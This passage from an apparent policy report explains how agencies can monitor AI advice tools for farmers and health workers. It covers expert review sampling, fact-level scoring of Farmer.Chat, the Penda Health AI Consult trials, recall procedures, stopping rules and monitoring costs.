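Suppose the team reviews 200 new answers a day and each takes five minutes. Second reviews add 40, and repeats bring the total to about 267. That is about 22 hours of work, or five and a half for each of the four reviewers. An agency with only one agronomist could manage about 50 new answers a day.

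With this workload, each reviewer would see about 33 repeats in a five-day week. If their new and old scores typically differ by 0.8 points, the average difference has a standard error of 0.8 ÷ √33, or about 0.14. A drift of 0.3 points in a reviewer's scores would be noticeable within a week or so.

The reviewers agreed more than 90 percent of the time on quantities such as doses. They agreed less on questions such as whether to use organic or chemical methods, where more than one answer can be right. But reviewers who agree may still be out of date. Pesticide approvals and pests' resistance can change within one to three years, so reviewers should have the current official list in front of them. They also need to know the area, since the right advice on rice pests differs between Bihar and western Kenya.

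### Scoring an answer fact by fact

A score of 4 out of 5 doesn't tell the agency what was missing. For a more exact test, Singh and colleagues broke expert-approved answers into single facts and counted how many the chatbot's answer contained. This is one of their examples, divided into five facts:

- Apply 120 kg of urea per hectare of rice.
- Split it into two doses.
- Apply the first 21 days after transplanting.
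- Apply the second after 45 days.
- Make sure the soil is moist beforehand.

Suppose a chatbot tells the farmer to split the urea into two doses, apply the first after 21 days and add compost. It has given two of the five approved facts, so its recall is 40 percent. Two of its own three facts are on the experts' list, so its precision is 67 percent. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision) = 50%

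The advice about compost may be good, but it lowers precision because the experts didn't mention it. Precision measures agreement with the experts' list, so a low figure doesn't prove that the chatbot's other statements are false.

The researchers also looked for contradictions. If the experts recommend 0.5 ml of an insecticide per litre of water and the chatbot recommends 5 ml, the answer gets a serious warning. A farmer following the chatbot's advice would put 75 ml in a 15-litre sprayer instead of 7.5 ml.

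In the main test, the researchers compared ordinary models with versions trained on the approved facts, using 1,197 questions they had kept out of training.

| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini, untrained | 26.2% | 64.3% | 37.2% |
| GPT-4o Mini, trained on expert answers | 50.3% | 53.3% | 51.8% |
| GPT-4o, trained on a larger mixed set | 58.7% | 54.9% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 13.4% | 94.2% | 23.5% |

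Training nearly doubled the small model's recall, but the trained model still left out half the approved facts. The untrained Llama model scored 94 percent on precision by giving very few facts, so a vendor shouldn't report precision alone.

Singh and colleagues accept the trained models' lower precision because they consider a missing dose or safety precaution more dangerous than a slightly imprecise tip. This is reasonable if the extra facts are harmless. But advice to add unnecessary compost lowers precision as much as a wrong dose does, so an agency should count contradictions separately.

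After a second model rewrote the answers to 200 pesticide questions in a friendlier style, the researchers found about six contradictions in the ordinary models' answers and three in the trained models' answers. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

These figures are weak evidence of how accurate Farmer.Chat is today. Digital Green was testing its own work, the questions were in English and about Bihar, and much better models have since replaced the ones it tested. The trained models also had to answer from memory, whereas the live service searched documents. The method is still useful, and an agency could apply it to a current chatbot with a few hundred local questions. The questions should cover weak areas, such as when to harvest vegetables, where the trained small model's F1 was only 22.7 percent.

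### Random or targeted review

Suppose a chatbot gives 8,000 answers a day and agronomists review 200 of them. One answer in 1,000 is dangerous, so there are eight dangerous answers a day. In a random sample, reviewers have a 2.5 percent chance of drawing any particular one. The chance that they see at least one that day is about

1 − (1 − 0.025)⁸ = 18%

If the fault continues, they will need about 15 days to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a dangerous answer. By then, the chatbot will have given 120 of them.

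Now suppose that all eight are among the day's 400 answers about pesticides, and the reviewers draw their 200 from those. They have a 50 percent chance of drawing each one, so the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − 0.5⁸ = 99.6%

On average they will find four dangerous answers a day, compared with one every five days under random review.

Under targeted review, nobody looks at the other 7,600 answers. If the chatbot begins giving the wrong dose of a cattle medicine, reviewers will never see the error. They will also miss any pesticide question that the software has filed under another topic, perhaps because it transcribed the product's name wrongly. Such misfiled questions are often the most likely to get a bad answer.

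Prioritizing frequent questions has a similar weakness. If 20 percent of question types make up 70 percent of the traffic, the remaining types still account for 2,400 answers a day.

A better plan is to draw 150 answers a day from the pesticide group and 50 at random from all answers. In this example, the reviewers would still have about a 98 percent chance of catching a dangerous pesticide answer each day. After 30 days they would have seen 1,500 random answers. If none were dangerous, the overall rate of dangerous answers would probably be below 0.2 percent, by the rule of three.

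The agency has to calculate a separate rate for each sample. Suppose reviewers find three dangerous answers among the 150 and none among the 50. Pooling the samples gives 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5 percent, which would mean 120 dangerous answers a day. The correct estimate for the pesticide group is 3 ÷ 150 × 400, or eight a day.

Software can check all 400 pesticide answers before farmers receive them. If all eight errors were wrong doses and the check missed 3.4 percent of them, as in the KrishokTech test, about one would get through every four days. Reviewers could then spend more time on answers the software can't judge. But they should still read some of the answers it passed, since real mistakes may be harder to spot than errors that developers insert.

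### Bharat-VISTAAR and Bharati

India has launched Bharat-VISTAAR, a national platform meant to reach 145 million farmers. It draws on weather forecasts, market prices, pest alerts, state databases and crop guidance from the Indian Council of Agricultural Research, according to The Secretariat's *AI In Agriculture*. It also connects to farmer IDs and ten central government schemes, including crop insurance and farm credit. Farmers can phone its voice assistant, Bharati, with questions, as Indian Cooperative's *‘Bharati AI’ Offers One-Call Farm Advice* (2026) reports.

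The number of languages it supports is less clear. The Secretariat describes audio in more than 11 regional languages, but it also quotes an official in Gujarat who said the platform was available only in English and Hindi and that Gujarati would follow.

Telangana agreed to join on November 12, 2026, and plans to start with the national chatbot and voice service in Telugu. Andhrajyothy reports targets of 15 to 21 days for a state portal and app, and 45 to 60 days for a WhatsApp chatbot. The state will add its own schemes and agriculture department circulars in stages over the following six months to a year. Until then, Bharati may answer fluently in Telugu without having the state's current rules. It should tell callers which state schemes it doesn't yet cover.

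There seem to be no published figures on how often Bharati's answers are right or how many farmers have complained. The same is true of Kisan e-Mitra, the older chatbot for questions about farm schemes. Kisan e-Mitra would be easier to check because many questions about schemes have a definite answer in government records, such as whether a payment has gone out. Software could compare thousands of answers with those records, but an agronomist would have to check advice about a diseased crop.

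Experts who spoke to The Secretariat also warned that AI advice could lead too many farmers to plant the same crop, causing its price to crash. Reviewing answers one by one can't reveal this, because each recommendation may be sensible by itself. The ministry would have to count how often Bharati recommends each crop in each district and compare the totals with what the market can absorb.

India has experts who could take difficult questions. Kisan Sarathi, a government advice service, has a network of 4,767 scientists and had handled 1.92 million queries by June 2026, according to IANS's *Kisan Sarathi connects nearly 3 crore farmers with digital advisory services* (2026). That averages about 1,050 queries a day since the service opened in July 2021, or fewer than two a week for each scientist. The scientists have other work, but this low average suggests a national service could send at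 least its riskiest questions to a person.

### Who answers for a lost crop

The Secretariat notes that it is unclear who is accountable if farmers lose money after following Bharat-VISTAAR's advice. As with any outsourced system, the ministry and the vendor can blame each other, and here both can also blame the official crop guidance.

A farmer seeking compensation would have to show what the chatbot recommended, that they followed the advice and that the advice caused the loss. After a phone call, they may have no record of what it recommended. The service should therefore send a text message with the crop, product, dose and a reference number, and keep its own log until well after the harvest.

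The cause is harder to establish, because drought or bad seed can also ruin a crop. An extension worker could compare the field with neighbouring ones. If similar fields nearby are healthy and the log contains a wrong dose, the agency has good reason to pay without a court case.

A small compensation fund may be affordable. Suppose the chatbot gives eight dangerous answers a day, farmers follow half of them, and each one followed causes a $200 loss. The fund would pay 1,460 claims of $200 a year, or $292,000, which is 10 cents for each of the chatbot's 2.92 million answers. The agency could make the vendor pay part of this, which would give the vendor a reason to find mistakes early.

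A faulty document in a chatbot's library can affect thousands of farms in a week, many more than one extension worker's mistake would. That is a reason to compensate farmers for the chatbot's bad advice, though a ministry may object that it doesn't compensate them for an extension worker's.

### What trials and surveys can show

The World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026) credits digital farming tools with helping to raise productivity. To test a claim like this, researchers need to compare farmers who get a chatbot with similar farmers who don't. Two large randomised trials of Farmer.Chat are under way, and neither has posted results.

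The Kenyan trial covers about 3,000 farmers in 600 villages in Nakuru County. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) describes four groups of 150 villages. One gets help installing Farmer.Chat, one watches a video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, one gets both and one gets neither. The researchers will measure farmers' use of advice, knowledge and farming practices, and then their yields, income and food security. The trial runs over two growing seasons and ends in March 2027.

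The Ethiopian trial covers 317 villages and more than 2,600 households in the Oromia region, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* (2026). In 106 villages, extension workers learn to use the app. In another 106, they also encourage farmers to use it. The remaining 105 get neither the training nor the encouragement. The trial ends in January 2028.

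The chatbot may be useful even if the trial in Ethiopia finds no clear rise in farm revenue. The researchers calculated that they have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of about 21 percent. The trial would probably miss a rise of 10 percent, which would still be valuable to a poor family.

A good average result would not show that the answers are safe either. About 1,500 households in the Kenyan trial are expected to get the app. If each asks ten questions and one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, they will receive about 15 dangerous answers. If those answers ruined a few fields, the average result would hardly change. The software will also have changed by the time either trial finishes, so agencies will still need to review its current answers.

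User surveys are quicker but mostly measure satisfaction. In 2025, 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Farmer.Chat users in Kenya by phone. Of those asked about trust, 82 percent called its recommendations very trustworthy, and 94 percent of all respondents said it had answered their questions completely. In Digital Green's own test, even the best models left out about 40 percent of the approved facts. The survey and the test covered different countries and systems, but farmers can't easily notice missing advice.

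The sample probably favoured satisfied users. Digital Green supplied the contacts, only 19 percent of the people approached took part, and 51 percent of respondents had a university-level education. Farmers who had a bad experience and stopped using the app may have been less willing to spend 40 minutes talking about it.

In a more revealing part of the survey, interviewers reminded farmers of a question they had asked and had them describe what they did next, without telling them what the chatbot had recommended. Analysts then compared the farmers' accounts with the logs and found that 49 percent of respondents had acted at least partly in line with the recommendation, and about 24 percent had followed it fully.

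These matches show that the advice influences what farmers do, but not that it is good advice. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs, and Farmer.Chat recommended two or three. The farmer reported increasing the feed from 50 to 70 kg a day, which isn't quite what the chatbot had suggested, and getting more milk.

Farmers may be unable to follow even correct advice. Among those who hadn't applied any advice recently, 19 percent cited money as a reason and 7 percent couldn't get the materials. An agency could learn more if, in addition to the survey, an agronomist judged the logged answers and an extension worker visited a random sample of the farms.

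### Recalling wrong advice

There seems to be no published account of anyone recalling a farming chatbot's advice the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty product. To do so, the agency would first need to find everyone who received the wrong answer. This is much easier if the log records which passages the chatbot used for each reply, because staff can then list every answer based on the faulty document and search the other answers for the same product or dose.

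If the chatbot looks up its facts in a document, correcting that document will usually fix future answers. If developers trained the facts into the model, deleting the document doesn't change what the model has learned, so they have to block the answer until they can retrain and test the model.

Suppose a wrong pesticide dose stays in the library for 30 days and 40 farmers a day receive it. The agency then has 1,200 farmers to reach. If each round of automated calls reaches half of those still on the list, three rounds leave 150. Staff could phone those 150 in 12.5 hours at five minutes a call. They should begin with the farmers who asked most recently, who are the least likely to have sprayed already.

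The message should name the crop and product, give the correct dose and explain what to do if the farmer has already used the wrong one. "Some information has changed" is too vague to be useful. The call should be in the language the farmer asked in and come from a number they recognise.

Farmers who hear the advice secondhand are also at risk. In the 60 Decibels survey, 79 percent of users had shared Farmer.Chat's advice in the previous month, typically with about five men and four women. If users shared this answer as widely, about 8,500 other people could have heard the wrong dose, and the agency has none of their phone numbers. It can ask the original farmers to pass on the correction, announce it on local radio and warn the shops that sell the product, so that shopkeepers can tell farmers the right dose when they buy it.

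A few days later, staff should phone 100 of the original farmers, chosen at random, and ask what dose they would use now. If 20 still answer wrongly, about 240 of the 1,200 probably would, and the agency needs to try again.

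## Monitoring AI that assists health workers

In a clinic, software can advise a trained health worker, who may know enough to reject a bad suggestion, whereas a farmer who gets advice from a chatbot usually decides alone whether to follow it. If health workers reliably reject bad suggestions, a ministry needs fewer checks of its own. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya.

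### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has about three years of medical training and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. The officer types notes into an electronic record. Whenever the officer finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, Penda's AI Consult software sends the notes so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of common mistakes. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

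A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing but can then leave everything unchanged.

In one case, an officer named Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. After a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, she listened to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

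### The 2025 study: fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave the AI Consult tool to about half the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

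Officers with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, in relative terms. The researchers calculated that the tool prevented one treatment error in every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. This implies that the share of visits in which raters found a treatment error fell from about 57 to 50 percent.

Most of this gain came after Penda began coaching its officers. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. Managers saw that officers were leaving many red alerts unresolved, so they appointed a champion in each clinic and showed officers how they compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. Among officers without the tool, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display, it stayed at about 40 percent.

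The study has some weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it and helped analyse the results. The raters saw only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones, which could make them look better even if they treated patients no differently. Pairs of doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Of the patients Penda reached by phone, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

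### The randomised trial: no clear benefit to patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether patients benefited, run at all 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and analysed 9,347 patients. They phoned the patients after three and 14 days. "Treatment failure" meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death.

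Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.77. Because failures are rare, this means roughly 23 percent fewer failures with the tool. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45 percent fewer failures to 8 percent more.

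The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions probably because the two groups attended different clinics. Zimmerman clinic supplied 1,088 of the patients with the tool but only 401 of those without it, while Pipeline clinic supplied 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where more patients had the tool, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how:

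| | Clinic A | Clinic B | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without the tool | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 70 of 5,000 (1.4%) |
| Failures with the tool | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) | 88 of 5,000 (1.8%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most patients treated with it attend clinic B, where failures are more common anyway. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic.

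The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate, but it rests on only 196 failures and a statistical model. The researchers report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this provides less support than 16 independent estimates would, because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. A ministry running its own trial can avoid most of this problem by randomising officers separately within each clinic, as Penda did in the 2025 study.

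In a review of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool again wrote better notes than those without it. Their odds of a better rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes were about 1.7 times as high. But the two groups did not clearly differ in how they prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how often they diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of the improvement may therefore be in the writing rather than the care.

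### Is the clinician a safeguard?

In the same trial, six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They judged 91.8 percent of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0 percent neutral and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5 percent of the advice fully and 57.3 percent partly, and ignored the rest. The physicians considered 71.6 percent of these decisions unjustified.

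Officers' main failing was that they didn't act fully on good advice. Only 82 of the 1,000 alerts contained neutral or unsafe advice, so even if officers handled all 82 badly, at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions involved advice that the panel considered sound.

They were also poor at rejecting bad advice, at least with an earlier version of the tool that officers had to open by pressing a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), doctors reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found that the software had given potentially harmful advice in 115 cases (7.8 percent). At least part of the advice appeared in the officer's final notes in 67 of these cases, so officers rejected only 42 percent of the potentially harmful recommendations. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had been harmed as a result.

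Across all 1,469 records, officers changed their notes in response to the tool 38 percent of the time, but when its advice was harmful, it got into the notes 58 percent of the time. If officers had been filtering the advice well, the second figure should have been much lower than the first. Officers may have taken up harmful advice more often because adding a drug takes seconds, while good advice often calls for another test or a longer examination.

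Officers may have had good reasons that the reviewers couldn't see. The patient might have been unable to pay for a test, or the pharmacy might have run out of a drug. One officer in the 2025 study complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes showed that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. The 71.6 percent is also a rough figure, given how often doctors in that study disagreed with one another. But even if the panel was wrong about half of those decisions, officers would still have mishandled more than a third of the serious alerts.

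Requiring officers to obey every alert would make them follow some unsafe advice. Of the 1,000 alerts, 918 gave sound advice and 42 gave unsafe advice. Obeying them all would still be better than ignoring them all unless a piece of unsafe advice did, on average, about 22 times as much harm as a piece of sound advice did good (918 ÷ 42). Some unsafe advice could do that much harm, such as recommending the wrong drug in pregnancy. Pressure to clear red alerts could also teach officers to write whatever turns the screen green, whether or not it is accurate.

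A better approach is to measure both how often officers ignore good advice and how often they follow bad advice. Managers can count unresolved red alerts and have officers choose a reason for each, such as "test unavailable", from a short list. To find out whether officers catch bad advice, trainers can plant wrong alerts in practice cases, since doing so in a real patient's record would be dangerous.

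When the software misses an error, officers get no alert to act on. In the 2025 study, raters found a treatment error in 34 percent of the visits where the software's last comment on treatment was green. A ministry that reviews only red alerts will miss all of these errors.

### Why patient outcomes alone can't monitor the tool

The trial's planners expected 2 percent of patients to have a treatment failure and designed the trial to detect a fall to 1 percent. A more modest improvement is much harder to see. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each group needs about

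n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. The 7.84 comes from the usual 95 percent confidence level and the 80 percent chance of detection. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.75 percent, n is about 46,000.

Patients of the same officer also tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The trial's planners multiplied their sample by 1.5 to allow for this. The same adjustment gives 69,000 patients per group, or 138,000 in all. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people.

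Two five-minute calls to each of 138,000 patients would take 23,000 hours of staff time. The developer might well have replaced the model by the time a ministry had the results. Harm is also hard to detect. If the tool raised the failure rate from 2.0 to 2.5 percent, a study would need almost 14,000 patients per group to detect the increase, before allowing for clustering.

Outcomes in primary care are insensitive to the quality of care partly because many patients get better whatever the clinic does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Patients' behaviour can also be misleading. In the 2025 study, 7.9 percent of patients who raters thought had been given inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those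 given only appropriate medicine. A clinic that handed out unnecessary antibiotics could therefore look better on this measure.

Errors in notes are common enough that a ministry needs only about 800 notes per group to detect a fall in treatment errors from 57 to 50 percent. It should therefore monitor the care its staff give and use outcomes mainly to look for serious harm. It shouldn't announce that the tool saves lives just because the notes have improved.

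### A monitoring scheme for 20 clinics

Suppose a ministry is introducing a similar tool in 20 public clinics that keep electronic records. Each clinic sees 50 patients a day, and together they see 25,000 a month. The ministry can't train every clinic at once, so it picks ten at random to start while the other ten wait.

**Note review.** Each month, doctors read 100 random notes from the clinics with the tool, 100 from the waiting clinics and 100 red alerts. They rate the care before seeing the software's comments and without knowing which clinic a note came from. Two doctors read each note in a quarter of the sample, because doctors often disagree. After eight months they will have read 800 notes from each group. A single month's figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so it can show only a sharp deterioration.

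The reviewers should come from outside the organisation that runs the tool. Penda's own staff checked 100 uses of the early version and found no unsafe advice, but the outside panel later found harmful advice in 7.8 percent of cases. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 100 uses would be about 1 in 3,000. The reviews covered different periods and types of request, but the reviewers probably also had different standards.

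Officers' own ratings cannot replace other checks on the software. In the 2025 study, officers rated only 12.5 percent of its responses, and 94.5 percent of those ratings were a thumbs up.

Without needing a doctor's judgment, a clerk can track care for marker conditions by calculating a few monthly figures, such as the share of malaria prescriptions that followed a positive test and the share of malnourished children referred for treatment. The conditions must be common locally to provide enough cases. Only 59 patients in the Nairobi trial received malaria drugs, far too few to compare the groups.

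**Incident reports.** Any staff member should be able to report harm or a near miss, and a doctor should then compare the report with the software's log. Penda's staff filed 12 such reports during the 2025 study, or about three per 10,000 visits. In the trial, researchers phoned patients and found 33 deaths and hospital admissions, or about 35 per 10,000 patients. The definitions differ, but the gap suggests that a ministry should also phone some patients, starting with the sickest.

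One of Penda's reports concerned a baby with low oxygen who died early in the rollout. The software had issued several red alerts, but at that stage officers couldn't always see them. Each morning, every clinic could check that its officers can see alerts by entering a dummy patient with no vital signs, which should trigger a red alert.

**Stopping rules.** An independent safety board could recommend suspending the Nairobi trial, and it reviewed the first 1,000 patients early. But the researchers set no formal rules for stopping the trial on the basis of the tool's effectiveness, reasoning that it only advised clinicians. Since clinicians proved a weak filter, a ministry should write its rules down in advance. It might pause the tool in these cases:

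- A doctor finds that the software's advice probably contributed to a death or serious injury.
- Reviewers judge the advice unsafe in ten or more of a month's 100 red alerts.
- The morning test fails and technicians can't repair the fault that day. The pause then applies only to that clinic.

If 4.2 percent of the advice is unsafe, as in the trial, the limit of ten will cause a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the unsafe share rose to 15 percent, the ministry would have about a 94 percent chance of noticing in the first month.

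Clinics still waiting for the tool serve as a comparison group. The software runs there in "shadow mode", recording alerts without showing them to officers. This lets the ministry check whether officers with the tool resolve problems that other officers leave unresolved. The ministry can also use shadow mode to test a new model before any officer sees its advice.

Shadow mode raises an ethical problem because it hides the tool's alerts from health workers. In the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing an officer who didn't have the tool, and the hidden log contained several red alerts calling for closer examination. Keeping some clinics waiting is easier to defend when the ministry has too few trainers to start everywhere, and the ministry should set a date for the wait to end.

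With invented wages of $15 an hour for doctors, $5 for clerks and $4 for callers, the monthly cost would be:

| Task | Work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Note review | 375 readings of 10 minutes | $938 |
| Marker conditions | 16 hours of a clerk's time | $80 |
| Incident reports | 8 reports, 2 hours of a doctor's time each | $240 |
| Calls to patients | 200 calls of 10 minutes | $133 |
| Shadow mode | 12,500 visits at 4 cents | $500 |
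| Total | | $1,891 |

Monitoring would therefore cost 7.6 cents per visit, more than the 4 cents per patient that running the model cost in the trial. Neither figure includes computers or internet access. The monitoring cost per visit falls as the programme grows, because 300 notes a month are enough for 200 clinics too.

Savings on medicines might cover the cost. In the trial, officers with the tool spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics, but this figure comes from an analysis the researchers added afterwards, and public clinics might save less if their drugs are cheaper.

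### Horizon1000 and clinics that use paper

Penda had years of experience with electronic records, regular audits of its officers' work and outside researchers. Few public clinics have any of these. The trial's researchers suggest that the tool might help more in clinics without them because there is more to improve. But Penda's officers improved little before the coaching began, so a clinic that receives only the software may gain very little.

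Horizon1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme that begins in Rwanda, will test this. Africa Briefing's *Rwanda to pilot AI healthcare in clinics* reports that the Rwandan pilot covers more than 50 clinics. *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Bill Gates has said Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will follow.

Rwanda is better prepared than most. About 97 percent of its people have internet access, and the Global Fund says that public facilities report less paperwork since investing in digital systems. But nearly all its primary health facilities worked entirely on paper until recently, according to Resolve to Save Lives' *How Rwanda is delivering better health outcomes with digital tools* (2026). Peter Sands, the head of the Global Fund, warned at the launch that many clinics elsewhere in Africa have no internet connection and some have no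 electricity.

AI Consult can't read paper notes. A nurse who sees 50 patients a day would need more than four hours to type up the notes at five minutes per patient. A clinic could use the software only for the patients most at risk, such as sick babies and pregnant women, but the nurse would have to recognise them first.

Paper records also make it harder to compare clinics that have the AI with clinics that don't. If the clinics that get the AI switch to electronic records at the same time, their notes will probably become fuller whether or not the AI helps. The ministry should introduce electronic records in both groups first and add the AI in one of them later.

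Some checks work without electronic records. If a clinic's laboratory book lists 200 positive malaria tests in a month and its pharmacy book lists 260 courses of malaria drugs, at least 60 patients got the drugs without a positive test there. This comparison would be useful in Rwanda, where malaria makes up about 70 percent of the cases that community health workers handle. Supervisors could also photograph a random sample of paper notes for a doctor to review.

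Local clinicians can replace some of the research support. Resolve to Save Lives' *45 Rwandan Clinicians Are Helping Shape Medical AI for Low-Resource Setting* describes another Rwandan pilot, in which 45 doctors and nurses are testing OpenEvidence, an American tool that answers medical questions from published research, and reporting where its advice doesn't suit local conditions. These are leading clinicians, though, who may notice mistakes that a nurse working alone would miss.

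Existing funding could cover monitoring. Horizon1000's $50 million averages $50,000 for each of its 1,000 clinics. The scheme above costs about $95 per clinic each month, or $3,400 over three years, which is 7 percent of that $50,000. The Gates Foundation has since committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI for health workers, farmers and teachers (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*). The foundation could require this kind of monitoring in every health project it funds.

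### What medical regulators require

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The trial still needed approval from an ethics committee, two county governments and the national science commission. The health ministry and the Digital Health Agency also approved the 2025 study.

These approvals were for research. An ethics committee can make researchers report deaths and protect patients' data during a study, but it doesn't normally supervise a clinic's software afterwards. AI Consult may therefore have had closer oversight during the study than it would in routine use, when far more patients are exposed. Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital who had no part in the trial, told Michigan Public that even approved AI can cause harm, so oversight has to continue.

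It is still unclear what regulators in Rwanda and the other Horizon1000 countries will require. A ministry that already licenses or funds the clinics doesn't have to wait for a new law on medical software. It could require each clinic to name a doctor responsible for the tool, record which version is in use and report serious harm within 48 hours, the deadline in the Nairobi trial. A regulator with few staff could then inspect the clinics with the most unresolved alerts or, just as worrying, no incident reports.

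### Community health workers

Community health workers have less training than clinical officers and often work alone. Munnee, Malumi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries*, tested whether a chatbot could help them. They recruited 12 doctors, 12 nurses and 12 community health workers in Lagos, Nigeria. Each answered 15 patients' questions about subjects such as pregnancy and contraception, first with their usual resources and then with ChatGPT-3.5. Clinicians who didn't know which answers were written with the chatbot's help rated those answers higher on every quality they assessed, including accuracy and safety, and the community health workers' answers improved most.

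Everyone answered the questions first without the chatbot and then with it, so some of the improvement may have come from answering them a second time. The study also dates from March 2024 and used a model that is now very old. Its findings on trust are probably less dated. Community health workers gained the most from ChatGPT and were also the least likely to question it. The typical community health worker strongly disagreed with the statement that they sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT, while doctors and nurses were closer to neutral.

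A ministry therefore shouldn't count on community health workers to catch the software's mistakes. It could limit the tool to a few conditions with simple national protocols, and have a nurse review a sample of each worker's cases every month.

Agreement between the worker and the software is weak evidence that either is right. *Ugandan AI Health Pilot Records High Agreement With Community Workers* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a system for detecting fever outbreaks in four Ugandan districts agreed closely with village health teams. But the system and the teams would also agree if both mistook pneumonia for malaria. Laboratory tests on a random sample of patients would show how often they make the same mistake.

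### Health chatbots for patients

When a patient asks a chatbot directly, no health worker sees the answer. Gates said at Horizon1000's launch that people in Africa should have a free AI "health advisor", so this kind of use is likely to grow.

Language matters more here than in a clinic, where the nurse can translate. Africanews' *Rwanda to test AI powered technology in clinics* (2026) reports that about 75 percent of Rwandans speak Kinyarwanda. In the same article, Audace Niyonkuru, who runs the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, told reporters that AI that doesn't work in Kinyarwanda would be a serious barrier to care.

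The published tests are mostly small. HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained one chatbot on more than 36,000 questions and answers about maternal health and another on 9,000 about vaccination. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026), Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, who work at HelpMum, tested each chatbot on 100 questions. The maternal health chatbot scored 4.9 percent better overall than the same model without the training.

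An average gain like this is little help in judging safety. Even if all 100 answers had been safe, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 3% (by the rule of three, at 95% confidence), or 300 a week for a service handling 10,000 questions a week. The developers say that such tools need rigorous validation before clinical use.

An agency can review the answers much the way agronomists review a farming chatbot's, but a patient with an emergency can't wait for the review. The software should check every message for danger signs, such as bleeding in pregnancy or a baby who won't feed, and tell the patient to get help at once if it finds one. Testers can send it 300 messages that contain danger signs, written the way local people write, with misspellings. If it catches all 300, it probably misses fewer than 1 percent of similar messages.

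The agency also has to count false alarms. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 weekly messages describe real emergencies. If the software catches 98 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, it will send about 547 people to a clinic, of whom 49 have an emergency. The extra patients could overwhelm a small clinic, and some will have paid for a long journey they didn't need. A nurse could phone the less urgent cases before they travel. Calling all 547 people for five minutes each would take about 46 hours a week, slightly more than one full-time job.

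## Finding people whom digital ID or payment systems shut out

The software in Penda's clinics logs every alert, including those that officers ignore. But when a fingerprint scanner or payment system shuts someone out, the agency may have no record of it. The device may have been offline, the phone number on file may belong to someone else, or the person may have stayed home after earlier failures.

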